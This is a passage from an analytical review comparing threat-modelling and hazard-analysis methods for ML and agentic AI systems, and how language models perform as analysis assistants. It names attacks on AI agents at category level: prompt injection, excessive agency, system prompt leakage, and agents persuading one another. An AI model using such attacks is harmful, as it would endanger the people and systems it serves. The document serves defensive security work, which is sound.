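The tool matched 32 of the 48 threats (67%), or 19 (40%) if only full matches count. The two outside annotators, each with five years' cybersecurity experience, disagreed about one of the 16 missed threats but eventually agreed that all 16 were valid and distinct from the matched ones. All 124 rows corresponded to something in the catalogue, so the tool added no new threats.

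Coverage was best for authority spoofing, at 8 of 9 threats, which is unsurprising because spoofing is one of STRIDE's six categories. It was worst for accountability, at 3 of 7. This is more surprising, because repudiation is also a STRIDE category and most of the accountability threats would help somebody deny a transaction. Students using STRIDE on ordinary software also found few repudiation threats, so the category may do little to help analysts find them. Some accountability threats also depend on details that are easy to overlook, such as a legal duty to delete personal data, which could destroy evidence needed in a later dispute.

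The 67% combines the results of all five runs. Aviv and colleagues don't report coverage for each design, although a company would normally run the tool on only one. Separate figures would help to test a suggestion from Bishop Fox about a flight-booking agent. Bishop Fox suggests that STRIDE is enough while the agent only retrieves data inside the company, because an ordinary program in its place would face much the same threats. It argues that MAESTRO becomes necessary when the agent gains more autonomy and outside connections. If so, the STRIDE tool should have missed a larger share of the threats to the marketplace than of those to the simplest design.

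### Whether the missed threats were serious

Aviv and colleagues rated eight of the 48 threats High in at least one design. They demonstrated all eight on a test system that they built because no complete public version of AP2 existed. They report the threats the tool missed only by family. In every family, the tool missed at least as many threats as were rated High, and it also matched at least as many. The tool could therefore have missed all eight High threats or none of them.

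A rough estimate is possible. If severity made no difference to which threats the tool missed within each family, the expected number of missed High threats would be

$$2\times\frac{4}{10} + 1\times\frac{1}{9} + 3\times\frac{4}{13} + 1\times\frac{3}{9} + 1\times\frac{4}{7} \approx 2.7$$

and the chance that it missed none would be about 1 in 40. Severity could well make a difference, though. People write more about serious attacks, so a language model may be more likely to know about them. Aviv and colleagues could settle the question by listing the 16 threats.

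The ratings seem fairly reproducible. One person assigned the original scores, and eight others from universities and industry then rated a sample of 25 threats. Each rated 15 threats, five that everyone rated and ten from one of two batches. They filled in the individual CVSS metrics and agent features, and the researchers worked out the severity band from their answers. The band matched the original in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

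That is high agreement, but the bands are broad. Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters can disagree about several features and still put a threat in the same band. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98, while Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. AC2 is less affected than alpha when most items fall into one category, which may explain much of the gap.

Agreement also doesn't show that the scale identifies the most dangerous threats. The newer AIVSS formula would also rate the reuse of an old payment authorisation High or Critical, without lowering any of the eight threats already rated that way, bringing the total to at least nine.

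Nobody rated the 124 STRIDE rows on this scale, but each row corresponds to a catalogued threat that already has a rating. Aviv and colleagues could therefore compare the ratings of the 32 matched threats with those of the 16 missed ones without collecting more data.

### How fair the AP2 comparison was

The 67% is a share of one team's list, and a list based on MAESTRO can also have gaps. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes several additions to an OWASP guide that uses MAESTRO's layers. Two of them concern an agent that becomes confused because its material comes from several agents with different roles, and agents that sway one another through tone or confidence. The AP2 catalogue does include one agent persuading another, so Aviv and colleagues seem to have gone beyond the OWASP guide in places.

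The tool added nothing, perhaps partly because the catalogue's entries are broad. Some entries combine several routes to the same failure, so a STRIDE row about any one of those routes could count as a match. A catalogue with narrower entries might have lacked that route, and the row would then have counted as new.

The two analyses also involved very different amounts of work. Before completing their list, Aviv and colleagues divided a transaction into five phases and described four kinds of attacker, 11 places to attack and 18 attacker capabilities. The tool made one attempt per design, using a written description. Some of the 16 extra threats may have come from Aviv and colleagues' preparation, which a careful team could also do before using STRIDE.

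Aviv and colleagues could have tested this by running an existing automated version of MAESTRO on the same descriptions. They left it out because it uses the framework behind their catalogue and so would not be an independent baseline. Even so, if it had also found about two-thirds of the threats, that would have suggested that the difference came more from researchers outperforming a language model than from MAESTRO outperforming STRIDE.

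Treating the tool as a generic method is also a problem. According to its changelog, STRIDE GPT has included OWASP's lists of threats to language models and agents since version 0.15. Selecting "Agentic AI application" adds both lists and a MAESTRO-inspired search for patterns such as shared memory and multiple agents. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.18.0 but don't say which type of application they selected. If they chose the agentic option, they compared MAESTRO with a mixture of STRIDE, OWASP and some of MAESTRO's own ideas, and STRIDE's six categories alone might have done worse.

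Even with the ordinary option, the language model had probably learned about attacks on AI agents during training. The 67% is therefore weak evidence on whether STRIDE would lead analysts to attacks on ML that they hadn't been taught about, which Shostack doubted.

Running the tool only once per design probably made it look worse, because a second run might have found some of the missing threats. Combining more runs can only raise coverage, but it also produces more rows to read. *AegisShield* (2025) uses 30 batches of runs to compare another language-model tool for STRIDE with threat models published by experts.

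The matching model could also have missed some of the tool's successes, and the annotators couldn't have noticed because they apparently did not receive the STRIDE rows. If the model missed a suitable row for four of the 16, coverage would rise to 75%. Aviv and colleagues corrected only one of the model's 32 positive verdicts, which suggests that it rarely proposes bad matches, but it may still miss good ones.

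A human STRIDE team might do better or worse. To draw the data-flow diagram, its members would have to decide where the tool servers and transaction records belong and which of them to trust. They might then notice that unsigned material flows into the shopping agent. A member with experience of payment disputes would know what evidence they require, which could help with the accountability threats. The team might also find threats that the catalogue lacks.

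However, student teams using STRIDE on ordinary software found only 36% of the threats that applied. Experienced analysts might find more, but not obviously more than 67%. The order in which they worked could also affect which threats they found. In the industrial study by Tuma and colleagues, participants who left risk until last found fewer high-priority threats but more medium- and low-priority ones, and finished early. Two human teams could therefore match the same number of AP2 threats but find different numbers of the eight rated High.

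A test with people would still need a better reference for judging the results. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge threat models against a reference written by an expert. Van Landuyt and colleagues, for example, collected results from experts and novices to use as baselines for language-model tools. The 2026 paper proposes using applications with known vulnerabilities instead. For AP2, someone could plant weaknesses in a test system and give its documents to a STRIDE team and a MAESTRO team, neither of which had helped to build it. This would favour neither method's list, but it would only test for weaknesses that the builder had thought of.

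### Three methods on an e-mail and reporting system

In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues published a comparison of three methods for generative AI. They narrowed 337 papers to eight, then chose methods that target generative AI, preferring those with a case study. This excluded Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI, which they classed as a method for traditional ML. The three methods were ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI and the AI-as-a-service (AIaaS) framework by Gulen and colleagues, which supplies STRIDE-based threat lists for data, models, processes and their environment.

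They applied all three to a small or medium-sized firm's system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. The analysis covered only four of the system's 10 processes and the flows in and out of them. These four handle attachments, e-mails, customer records and reports. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe all four as aided by generative AI, but elsewhere count only three such processes.

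They measured coverage against nine of the ten categories in the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. They left out vector and embedding weaknesses, which didn't apply to the system.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
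| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Categories covered | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues concluded that ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support. It covered the same four categories as ADMIn but linked them to more parts of the system. ThreatFinderAI had 21 pairings of a category with a process or data flow, compared with 18 for ADMIn and 15 for AIaaS. That lead is small, and some of it depends on how finely each method divides the same problem.

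AIaaS missed prompt injection, which looks like a serious failure because the system reads e-mails from strangers. However, the framework does cover evasion, which is close to prompt injection. In this system, evasion means manipulating an outside input to change the model's behaviour or get around the intended processing. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues deliberately mapped threats to OWASP categories only when the correspondence was clear. That rule is sensible, but a looser one could have given all three methods four categories each.

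More importantly, none of the three methods covered supply chain risks or excessive agency. Supply chain risks are probably among the most relevant to the firm because it doesn't build its own models. It uses language models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and runs much of the system on Microsoft's Power Platform.

The narrow scope may have contributed to this, because a flaw in a supplier's software can begin outside the four processes, and improper output handling often depends on how another part of the system uses a model's answer. But Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that none of the methods had a threat catalogue or diagram symbols for items such as third-party ML libraries, so a wider scope might not have been enough.

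Measuring the methods against OWASP's list also makes it hard to say how useful they were. The list is free, and a developer who went through its ten entries directly would consider all nine applicable categories. A method can still help by showing where in the system each threat applies, or by finding threats that aren't on the list. The study gives some information about where threats apply but doesn't count threats outside the list.

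Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe plain STRIDE as insufficient for the risks of generative AI, but they did not run it, so their study doesn't test this claim. Running it would have been a modest addition, because the four processes and their flows give only about 55 combinations of element and STRIDE category to consider.

STRIDE might have done about as well as AIaaS. Its information disclosure, tampering and denial of service categories roughly match the three OWASP categories that AIaaS covered. The AIaaS framework doesn't explicitly list data poisoning, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that an analyst can handle it through STRIDE's tampering category. An analyst using STRIDE's elevation of privilege category might even have found excessive agency, which all three newer methods missed. These are guesses, and an analyst who knew nothing about language models could have missed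 most of the OWASP list.

### What seven developers thought

Seven of the firm's developers read a report describing the three methods, their findings and their OWASP coverage, but did not apply the methods themselves. They then rated each method on a six-point scale for seven qualities, including whether it found important threats, whether it found threats they would have missed, and how much effort regular use would take.

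ThreatFinderAI received the highest average rating for every quality. It did especially well on threats from generative AI and on effort, perhaps because it was the only one of the three with a software tool. The effort ratings are weak evidence, though, because the developers were judging work they had only read about.

More surprisingly, the developers rated AIaaS above ADMIn for newness, meaning how well it found threats they would have overlooked, even though only ADMIn had found prompt injection under the study's mapping. When asked which threats were most valuable, they consistently named prompt injection, which one called "a real eye-opener", along with data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information.

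Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn scored lower because one of its three main targets is the model, which this firm rents. They also note that the other two methods describe threats in more detail. If that detail is why they scored higher, the ratings partly measure how well a method explains its findings. Better explanations help a team act on the threats, but they don't show that the method found more of them.

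All three methods got their lowest ratings for socio-technical threats, such as staff trusting a model's output too readily, which fits the coverage results. The study doesn't rate the severity of any threat or report how long each analysis took, so it can't show whether ThreatFinderAI found more serious problems or took less time.

### Safety and security methods on a networked ship

Generic methods can also differ greatly in what they find, especially when one comes from safety and another from security. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applied three methods to a model of a ship with networked controls and no learned component. STPA-Sec is a version of STPA that includes attacks. CORAS analysts draw diagrams that trace how a threat could exploit a weakness, cause an unwanted incident and damage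 an asset.

The comparison focused on the ship's ballast tanks, which hold water to keep the ship balanced. A bridge controller sends information to an engine controller, which signals a pump to change the water level.

| Method | What the researchers examined | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | One command, "start pump" | 17 unsafe control actions |
| STRIDE | Three components: bridge controller, engine controller and ballast tank | 18 threats, of which 7 were high risk, 6 medium and 5 low |
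| CORAS | The same three components and the ship as a whole | Threat and risk diagrams, with no total |

The totals of 17 and 18 are close only by coincidence. The STRIDE total of 18 is six categories for each of three components, so a fourth component would have made it 24. The STPA-Sec total would also have grown if the analysis had included a second command.

Some of the 17 unsafe control actions repeat each other. An outside hacker taking over the engine controller is listed once as a reason for giving an unsafe command and again as a reason for not giving a necessary one. Human involvement and component failure are also listed twice each. Under the rules in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, all of these would be causes, which belong in the next step. The entry about the pump running longer than necessary fits the rules better.

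Sahay and colleagues found the same main danger with all three methods, a wrong water level that unbalances the ship, but the methods differed in what they showed about how it could happen. STPA-Sec showed that the engine controller could pass on wrong information from the bridge while every component worked properly, but not how an attacker would gain control of the engine controller. STRIDE produced a systematic list of attacks on each component but left out accidents. CORAS covered attackers, poorly trained crew and bad maintenance in the same diagrams, but relied on experts' brainstorming rather than a systematic method to find the threats.

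STRIDE also covered confidentiality, which Sahay and colleagues say the causal factors in STPA-Sec leave out. This made little difference on the ship, where they rated information disclosure low risk for all three components. It would matter more for an e-mail agent with access to customers' records.

The risk ratings are hard to compare across the methods because Sahay and colleagues assumed that the ship already had some defences for STRIDE but very few for CORAS. They also reported likelihood inconsistently, as medium for every STRIDE threat in the text but low for 11 of the 18 in the tables. The same researchers applied all three methods, and they did not report how many findings the methods shared or how long each analysis took.

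They recommend using STRIDE threats as an input to STPA-Sec and CORAS. In their demonstration, they add spoofing, tampering, repudiation and denial of service to the CORAS diagram for the ballast tank. All four lead to the wrong water level, an incident already on the diagram, so combining the methods mainly added causes in this example. This could still be worthwhile, because a defence against a worn-out pump wouldn't stop someone from sending the pump false commands.

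### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years seems to have had people apply both plain STRIDE and an ML-specific method to the same ML system and count the findings. Researchers more often adapt one method and apply it alone. For example, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) adapted STRIDE to cover conventional attacks, attacks on ML and threats specific to language models together. Their study shows that one method can cover all three, but not which of the threats they would have found with plain STRIDE.

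In a much larger comparison, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats to systems with several AI agents. They judged how well each framework's guidance addressed each threat, on a three-point scale. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest, with 65.3%. This score isn't comparable to the 67% from the AP2 study, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't apply the frameworks to a system.

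The 65.3% makes more sense as an average score of about 1.96 out of 3 than as a share of threats covered. The abstract also says that no framework covered a majority of any single category, which would be impossible if the leading one had covered 65.3% of the whole list. If the lowest score is 1, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still get 33%.

The list was also likely to produce low scores. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model suggest about 1,700 threats and explain how each differed from risks already documented for single agents. An expert in agent systems then reviewed them. This is a reasonable way to look for gaps in existing guidance, but it leaves out much of what the guidance was written to cover. A company with one agent, like the one that answers e-mails and pays refunds, would learn little from the ranking.

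Outside ML, *ISADM* (2025) compares STRIDE, MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and a method that combines the two, using the theft from Bangladesh Bank as its example. It argues that STRIDE would have identified threats such as phishing without showing which ones banks most often face. ATT&CK would have given the bank a long list of techniques without showing which parts of its systems were most exposed. The combined method produced a shorter list that included the techniques the thieves had used.

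This result is limited evidence for the combined method, because the researchers designed the method and already knew how the theft had happened. Their reasoning could still apply to ML. A company could use a data-flow diagram to see which parts of its system outsiders can reach, then use ATLAS to look up known attacks on those parts. For the e-mail agent, the company would focus on customers' messages and the ticket archive, and could skip attacks that require access it never gives to outsiders. Researchers could test whether this combination finds more than STRIDE or ATLAS alone by trying it on a system whose weaknesses they don't already know.

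## What an analysis costs, and what language models change

Combining STRIDE with ATLAS, or HAZOP with STPA, means doing two analyses. Few comparisons report how much effort each method took. Those that report hours usually count only the initial analysis and leave out training and later updates.

### Where the time goes

People have to learn a method, model the system, generate findings, review them, and update the analysis when the system changes. Each method makes some of these steps take more work. The table is a judgement based on the evidence so far, since the studies that timed their analysts didn't time every step.

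| Method | Heaviest work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Generating | A whole team considers every combination, so the e-mail agent's 12 hours of meetings would cost five people 60 hours |
| FMEA | Generating | Each failure mode needs an effect, a cause and usually three ratings |
| STPA | Learning, modelling | Analysts need some control engineering to draw a useful diagram |
| STRIDE | Generating | The checklists are long, and students spent about half their time writing up threats |
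| MAESTRO and threat catalogues | Reviewing, updating | Many entries don't apply, and the lists keep changing |
| HILLS and DeepSTPA | Modelling, updating | Somebody has to describe the training process and the inside of the model, and both can change |

When a team retrains its model, how much of the analysis it has to update depends on what the findings are about. After each retraining, the company with the e-mail agent would have to check again whether the ticket archive covers every product and whether the model handles Polish e-mails properly. But the finding that nothing reports payments back to the agent stays true until someone changes the software. Findings about control and feedback probably stay valid longer than findings about data. Findings about a model's layers may no longer apply if the team changes supplier.

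### A timed experiment with students

The best figures on how long an analysis takes come from Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, who had rotating groups of students use STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis (FTA). An analyst using FTA starts with one bad outcome and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

The 21 students worked in three groups of seven. They analysed the software in a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. For each task, a group had two hours of training in the method and then up to two hours to list safety requirements.

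| Method | Average time | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 116 minutes | 44% | 70% |
| FMEA | 94 minutes | 33% | 63% |
| FTA | 88 minutes | 23% | 40% |

STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than FTA, and both differences were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe FMEA and FTA as more efficient because they took less time. But the STPA groups reported more in total, and slightly more per hour than the FMEA groups.

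The true difference in time may be larger. The only whole-minute times that fit the published mean, median and standard deviation for STPA are 112, 115 and 120. One group therefore used the full two hours and might have continued if it had more time.

The 44% is also limited evidence for STPA. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner added the lists together without removing duplicates across methods. They don't report checking whether the requirements were valid, either. The result shows that the STPA groups wrote longer lists, but not how many of the extra requirements were new or correct. The share of types covered is better evidence of variety, and STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA on that measure.

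These times are only weak evidence for ML systems. The students received design documents for small systems with an obvious controller and no learned component. An ML team may first have to find out where its data came from and who decides when to retrain. The researchers in the text-to-image study needed workshops and interviews before they could start, so 22 minutes would have made little difference to them. Training in the experiment also lasted two hours for every method. If STPA takes longer to learn, as Google's experience suggests, the comparison would leave out much of the time it requires.

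### STPA at Google

Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes several years of trying to spread STPA through the company. The first class, in 2021, had 40 people. Staff found examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interesting but couldn't see how they applied to software with no physical machinery, so the instructors began using examples from Google.

They then ran a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors had trouble learning enough about each one to give useful advice. Teaching people how much detail to leave out was especially hard, although a small diagram is quick to draw once someone knows what to include. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, and one with only four was enough to show that a controller lacked information it needed.

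A later three-day workshop covered the whole method. It filled within a few days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. Google has since been preparing short recorded lessons with homework, so that people begin analysing their own system while they learn.

The analysis itself seems to take a manageable amount of work once a team has an expert. Falzone and Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, report "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" for some of the company's most complex systems. They say this work revealed hundreds of scenarios, but they don't give the number of weeks or compare the results with another method.

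They illustrate the method with an outage from 2021. A program that reduces unused computing quotas received a figure that was too low for one important service. It planned a cut and held it for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody received a warning. Engineers had concentrated on how the program calculated quotas and understood much less about the information it received. This resembles the missing payment report that let the e-mail agent refund the lamp twice. It also suggests why working on a control structure can be useful before anyone lists an unsafe command.

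A smaller analysis can take much less time. In *STPA for Program Management Burden or Boon* (2025), two facilitators and a programme owner, apparently at Google, met for about an hour a week for four months, or roughly 50 person-hours, to analyse a programme that selects training materials about generative AI. They describe the result as accurate but not exhaustive.

One speaker in *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) had spent five years applying STPA and a related method to dozens of Google's internal systems. The company evidently considers the effort worthwhile. However, these accounts all come from people who use or teach STPA, and Google has far more engineers to train than most companies.

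### What ML practitioners thought

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of ML. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and only two engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for another ten.

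The participants liked the structure of both methods. Many already brainstormed possible harms, and they thought FMEA's sequence of functions, failures, effects and causes would make this more systematic. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose, and that it shows how a model fits in with staff and other software.

The participants were less confident that either method would suit the pace of their companies. Companies reward product teams for launching features, and work on risks can delay a launch. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new kind of employee. The participants expected STPA to need more training and more coordination between teams, whereas many already knew something like FMEA. They wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it.

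More time wouldn't solve every problem they raised. Some doubted that anyone could divide a large model into separate functions for FMEA or draw a control structure for the model itself. One researcher said it was often impossible to tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely, which would make FMEA's ratings little more than guesses. Others wondered how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no specific intended use. That last problem is less serious for the e-mail agent, because the company knows what the agent is for.

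The interviews recorded first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. They are good evidence of what might discourage a company from starting an analysis, but they can't show how long one would take or whether people would change their minds after trying it.

### Handing the steps to a language model

Hong and colleagues proposed using a language model to reduce the time and expertise that STPA requires. They used GPT-4o to help analyze their trail assistant, listing 20 groups of people the assistant might affect, then 145 things those people could lose, then the hazards behind each loss. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated the hazard that the assistant might send hikers into ecologically sensitive areas.

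The model next suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard, so covering all 50 merged hazards would have given Hong and colleagues 500 to 750 suggestions to judge. They developed safeguards for only three of the hazards, and then looked for unsafe versions of one command. They found the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they warn that developers with no safety training might do it superficially.

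The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* gives the language model less freedom. The model still proposes the losses, hazards and control structure, but an ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. The tool then automatically checks for problems such as vague wording and standards that don't exist. If it finds errors, it won't produce a PDF unless an engineer gives a reason for overriding them.

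This stops the model from silently skipping one of the four types, but it doesn't guarantee that every unsafe control action will appear. Each slot holds one entry, but the e-mail agent's refund command had four unsafe control actions of the second type alone. With only one slot for them, the model would probably enter the refund of an invalid claim and could leave out the repeat refund. The model can also leave a command out of the control structure, in which case the program creates no slots for it.

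The analysis may be incomplete even when every slot in the table is filled. One model's answers for eight slots broke off partway through, and the tool recorded them as not applicable. The tool also logged the problem, so an engineer could find it, but someone reading only the table might assume the model had analyzed those cases.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of model. When five models analysed emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. With one entry per slot, 183 entries require at least 46 commands, so much of the difference probably comes from the control structures the models drew. A team using the tool should therefore check the control structure before reading the entries. The tool's interactive mode allows this by letting an engineer revise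 the analysis after each step.

### How good the generated findings are

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) reports an early test in which ChatGPT was asked 78 questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether opening a valve too early could make the water dangerously hot. Diemert and Weber found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%, and many answers contained both. The share of words they marked as incorrect rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 17% for the second and 36% for the most complicated.

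Later results have varied widely. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a 2024 study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that GPT-4 wrote. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, reported much better results with GPT-4o, which they gave a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's brakes and lists of losses and hazards. Reviewers judged 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios (98%) to be correct and useful.

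The 98% score is hard to accept because 22 of the 50 scenarios were about other systems, whose hazards Raeisdanaei and colleagues had included in the prompt. One scenario in this analysis of aircraft brakes was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the paper defines a scenario as incorrect if it doesn't concern the system under analysis. If those 22 were counted as incorrect, the score would be 27 out of 50, or 54%. The brake example also comes from the STPA handbook, so GPT-4o may have seen a published analysis of it during training.

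The 78% for unsafe control actions is more believable, since all of those actions concerned the brakes. It is also much higher than the 19% to 37% of scenarios that made sense in the 2026 HAZOP test. But the two tests used different systems and different standards for a good answer, so they don't show that language models are better at STPA than at HAZOP.

The models in these tests are now well behind the best available, so current error rates may be lower. The 2026 tool provides some evidence that better models help. When the tool analysed its own design, two Claude models together identified all eight principles its developers had derived for governing such tools, while GPT-4o and a smaller version identified three. This was a keyword count, so it shows that the stronger models raised the right subjects but not that they analysed them correctly.

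A more serious gap is that neither Diemert and Weber nor Raeisdanaei and colleagues measured how many real problems the models missed, because they graded only what the models wrote. A reviewer can delete a wrong entry in seconds but has nothing to correct when an entry is missing.

### The competence shadow

Siddique argues that a generated list can also make people worse at finding the hazards it misses, an effect the paper calls the competence shadow. Siddique gives four causes. People take the list as a guide to what kinds of problem belong in the analysis, so other kinds become harder to think of. Checking the list is a limited task with visible progress, so people spend less time searching for anything new. They may lose confidence in a hazard that the model didn't list and leave it out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

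For example, a language model might list 20 ways for the e-mail agent to pay an invalid claim. A reviewer who spends the afternoon checking them may not think about the refund policy that requires a printed receipt from online customers.

Siddique expresses the argument as a formula. Suppose the model finds a share $q_{AI}$ of the safety problems and a person working alone would find a share $q_h$. If one person reviews the model's list, the share they find together is

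$$q_{AI} + (1 - q_{AI}) \times s \times q_h$$

where $s$ is how much of their usual ability the reviewer keeps. In Siddique's example, the four causes leave the reviewer with 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of that ability, which multiply to about 10%. If the model finds 65% of the problems and the person would find 85%, the result is

$$0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.10 \times 0.85 \approx 0.68$$

so the person would have done better without the model.

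Siddique chose these percentages as illustrations and did not measure them. The 30% has the largest effect. It is based on the assumptions that reviewers spend 70% of their effort on checking and that their chance of finding anything new falls in proportion. But people probably find the most obvious problems first, so someone with 30% of the time might find well over 30% of the problems. Siddique also makes an error in the other direction, saying that the model would have to find 74% of the problems for the pair to match the person alone, when the formula gives about 84%.

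Most of the evidence for the argument comes from other kinds of work. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This result makes the competence shadow plausible, but hazard analysts may behave differently because looking for omissions is part of their job.

Some earlier work on hazard analysis suggests the opposite. Diemert and Weber found that reading ChatGPT's reasoning, including reasoning that was wrong, made them think critically and often led them to new insights. Raeisdanaei and colleagues suggest that a model could help an engineer overcome confirmation bias. Hong and colleagues reported hazards they thought they would otherwise have missed. But none of these studies compared people who saw a model's list with people who worked alone, so they can't show which effect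 is stronger.

Siddique proposes changing the order of work. In one option, several people and the model analyse the system separately and then combine their lists. This raises the share found in the example to 88%, but it uses three people instead of the one in the earlier calculation. By the same formula, three people without the model would also find about 88%, so nearly all of the improvement over one person comes from the extra people.

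Alternatively, a person can finish an analysis first and then ask the model what is missing. Siddique estimates that this would find 90% of the problems, compared with 85% for the person alone. This seems the more practical choice for a small company, but it saves none of the person's time on the analysis, since they still have to do all of it.

### Whether review becomes the main cost

Using a language model to generate the entries does seem to shift much of the work to review. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At two minutes each, checking them all would take a person more than 13 hours, longer than the 10 to 12 hours that one author spent on each entire analysis in the text-to-image study. The reviewer would get far more entries for the time, but many would probably be repetitive or trivial.

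The company could review less by setting priorities early. It could choose the few losses it cares about most, check the control structure, and generate entries only for commands that could cause those losses. For the e-mail agent, it might start with the refund command and postpone commands that affect only the tone of a reply. Hong and colleagues deliberately went beyond severe losses, which is partly why their list is so long.

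A language model could also reduce the work of updating an analysis. After each retraining, the company could run the tool again and use its built-in feature to compare the new analysis with the old one. But wording varies between runs. For most kinds of finding, the tool's match rates between different models were 43 to 61 percentage points lower when it matched findings by shared words than when it used a method based on meaning. If the comparison of old and new analyses has the same weakness, an engineer could spend hours reading reported changes that are only differences in wording. A new run also would not reveal that the latest tickets omit a product unless someone gave the model information about the tickets.

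This weakens the case for choosing FMEA over STPA for its speed. The extra 22 minutes that students spent on STPA went on work that a language model can now draft, such as listing unsafe commands. With FMEA, somebody must also check the ratings, and Siddique cites research by Collier and colleagues in which language models were adequate at thinking of hazards but struggled with numerical risk assessment. A company that lets a model write the first draft should therefore compare the methods by how long people take to check and correct the results.

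The quicker method still has an advantage if people do their analysis before the model does, as Siddique recommends. The e-mail company's staff could hold a short HAZOP, which needs little training, on the refund requests and then have a model draft an STPA. They would review only the entries missing from their own list. A trial of this would need to record the hours spent on both analyses and the number of valid findings the model added.
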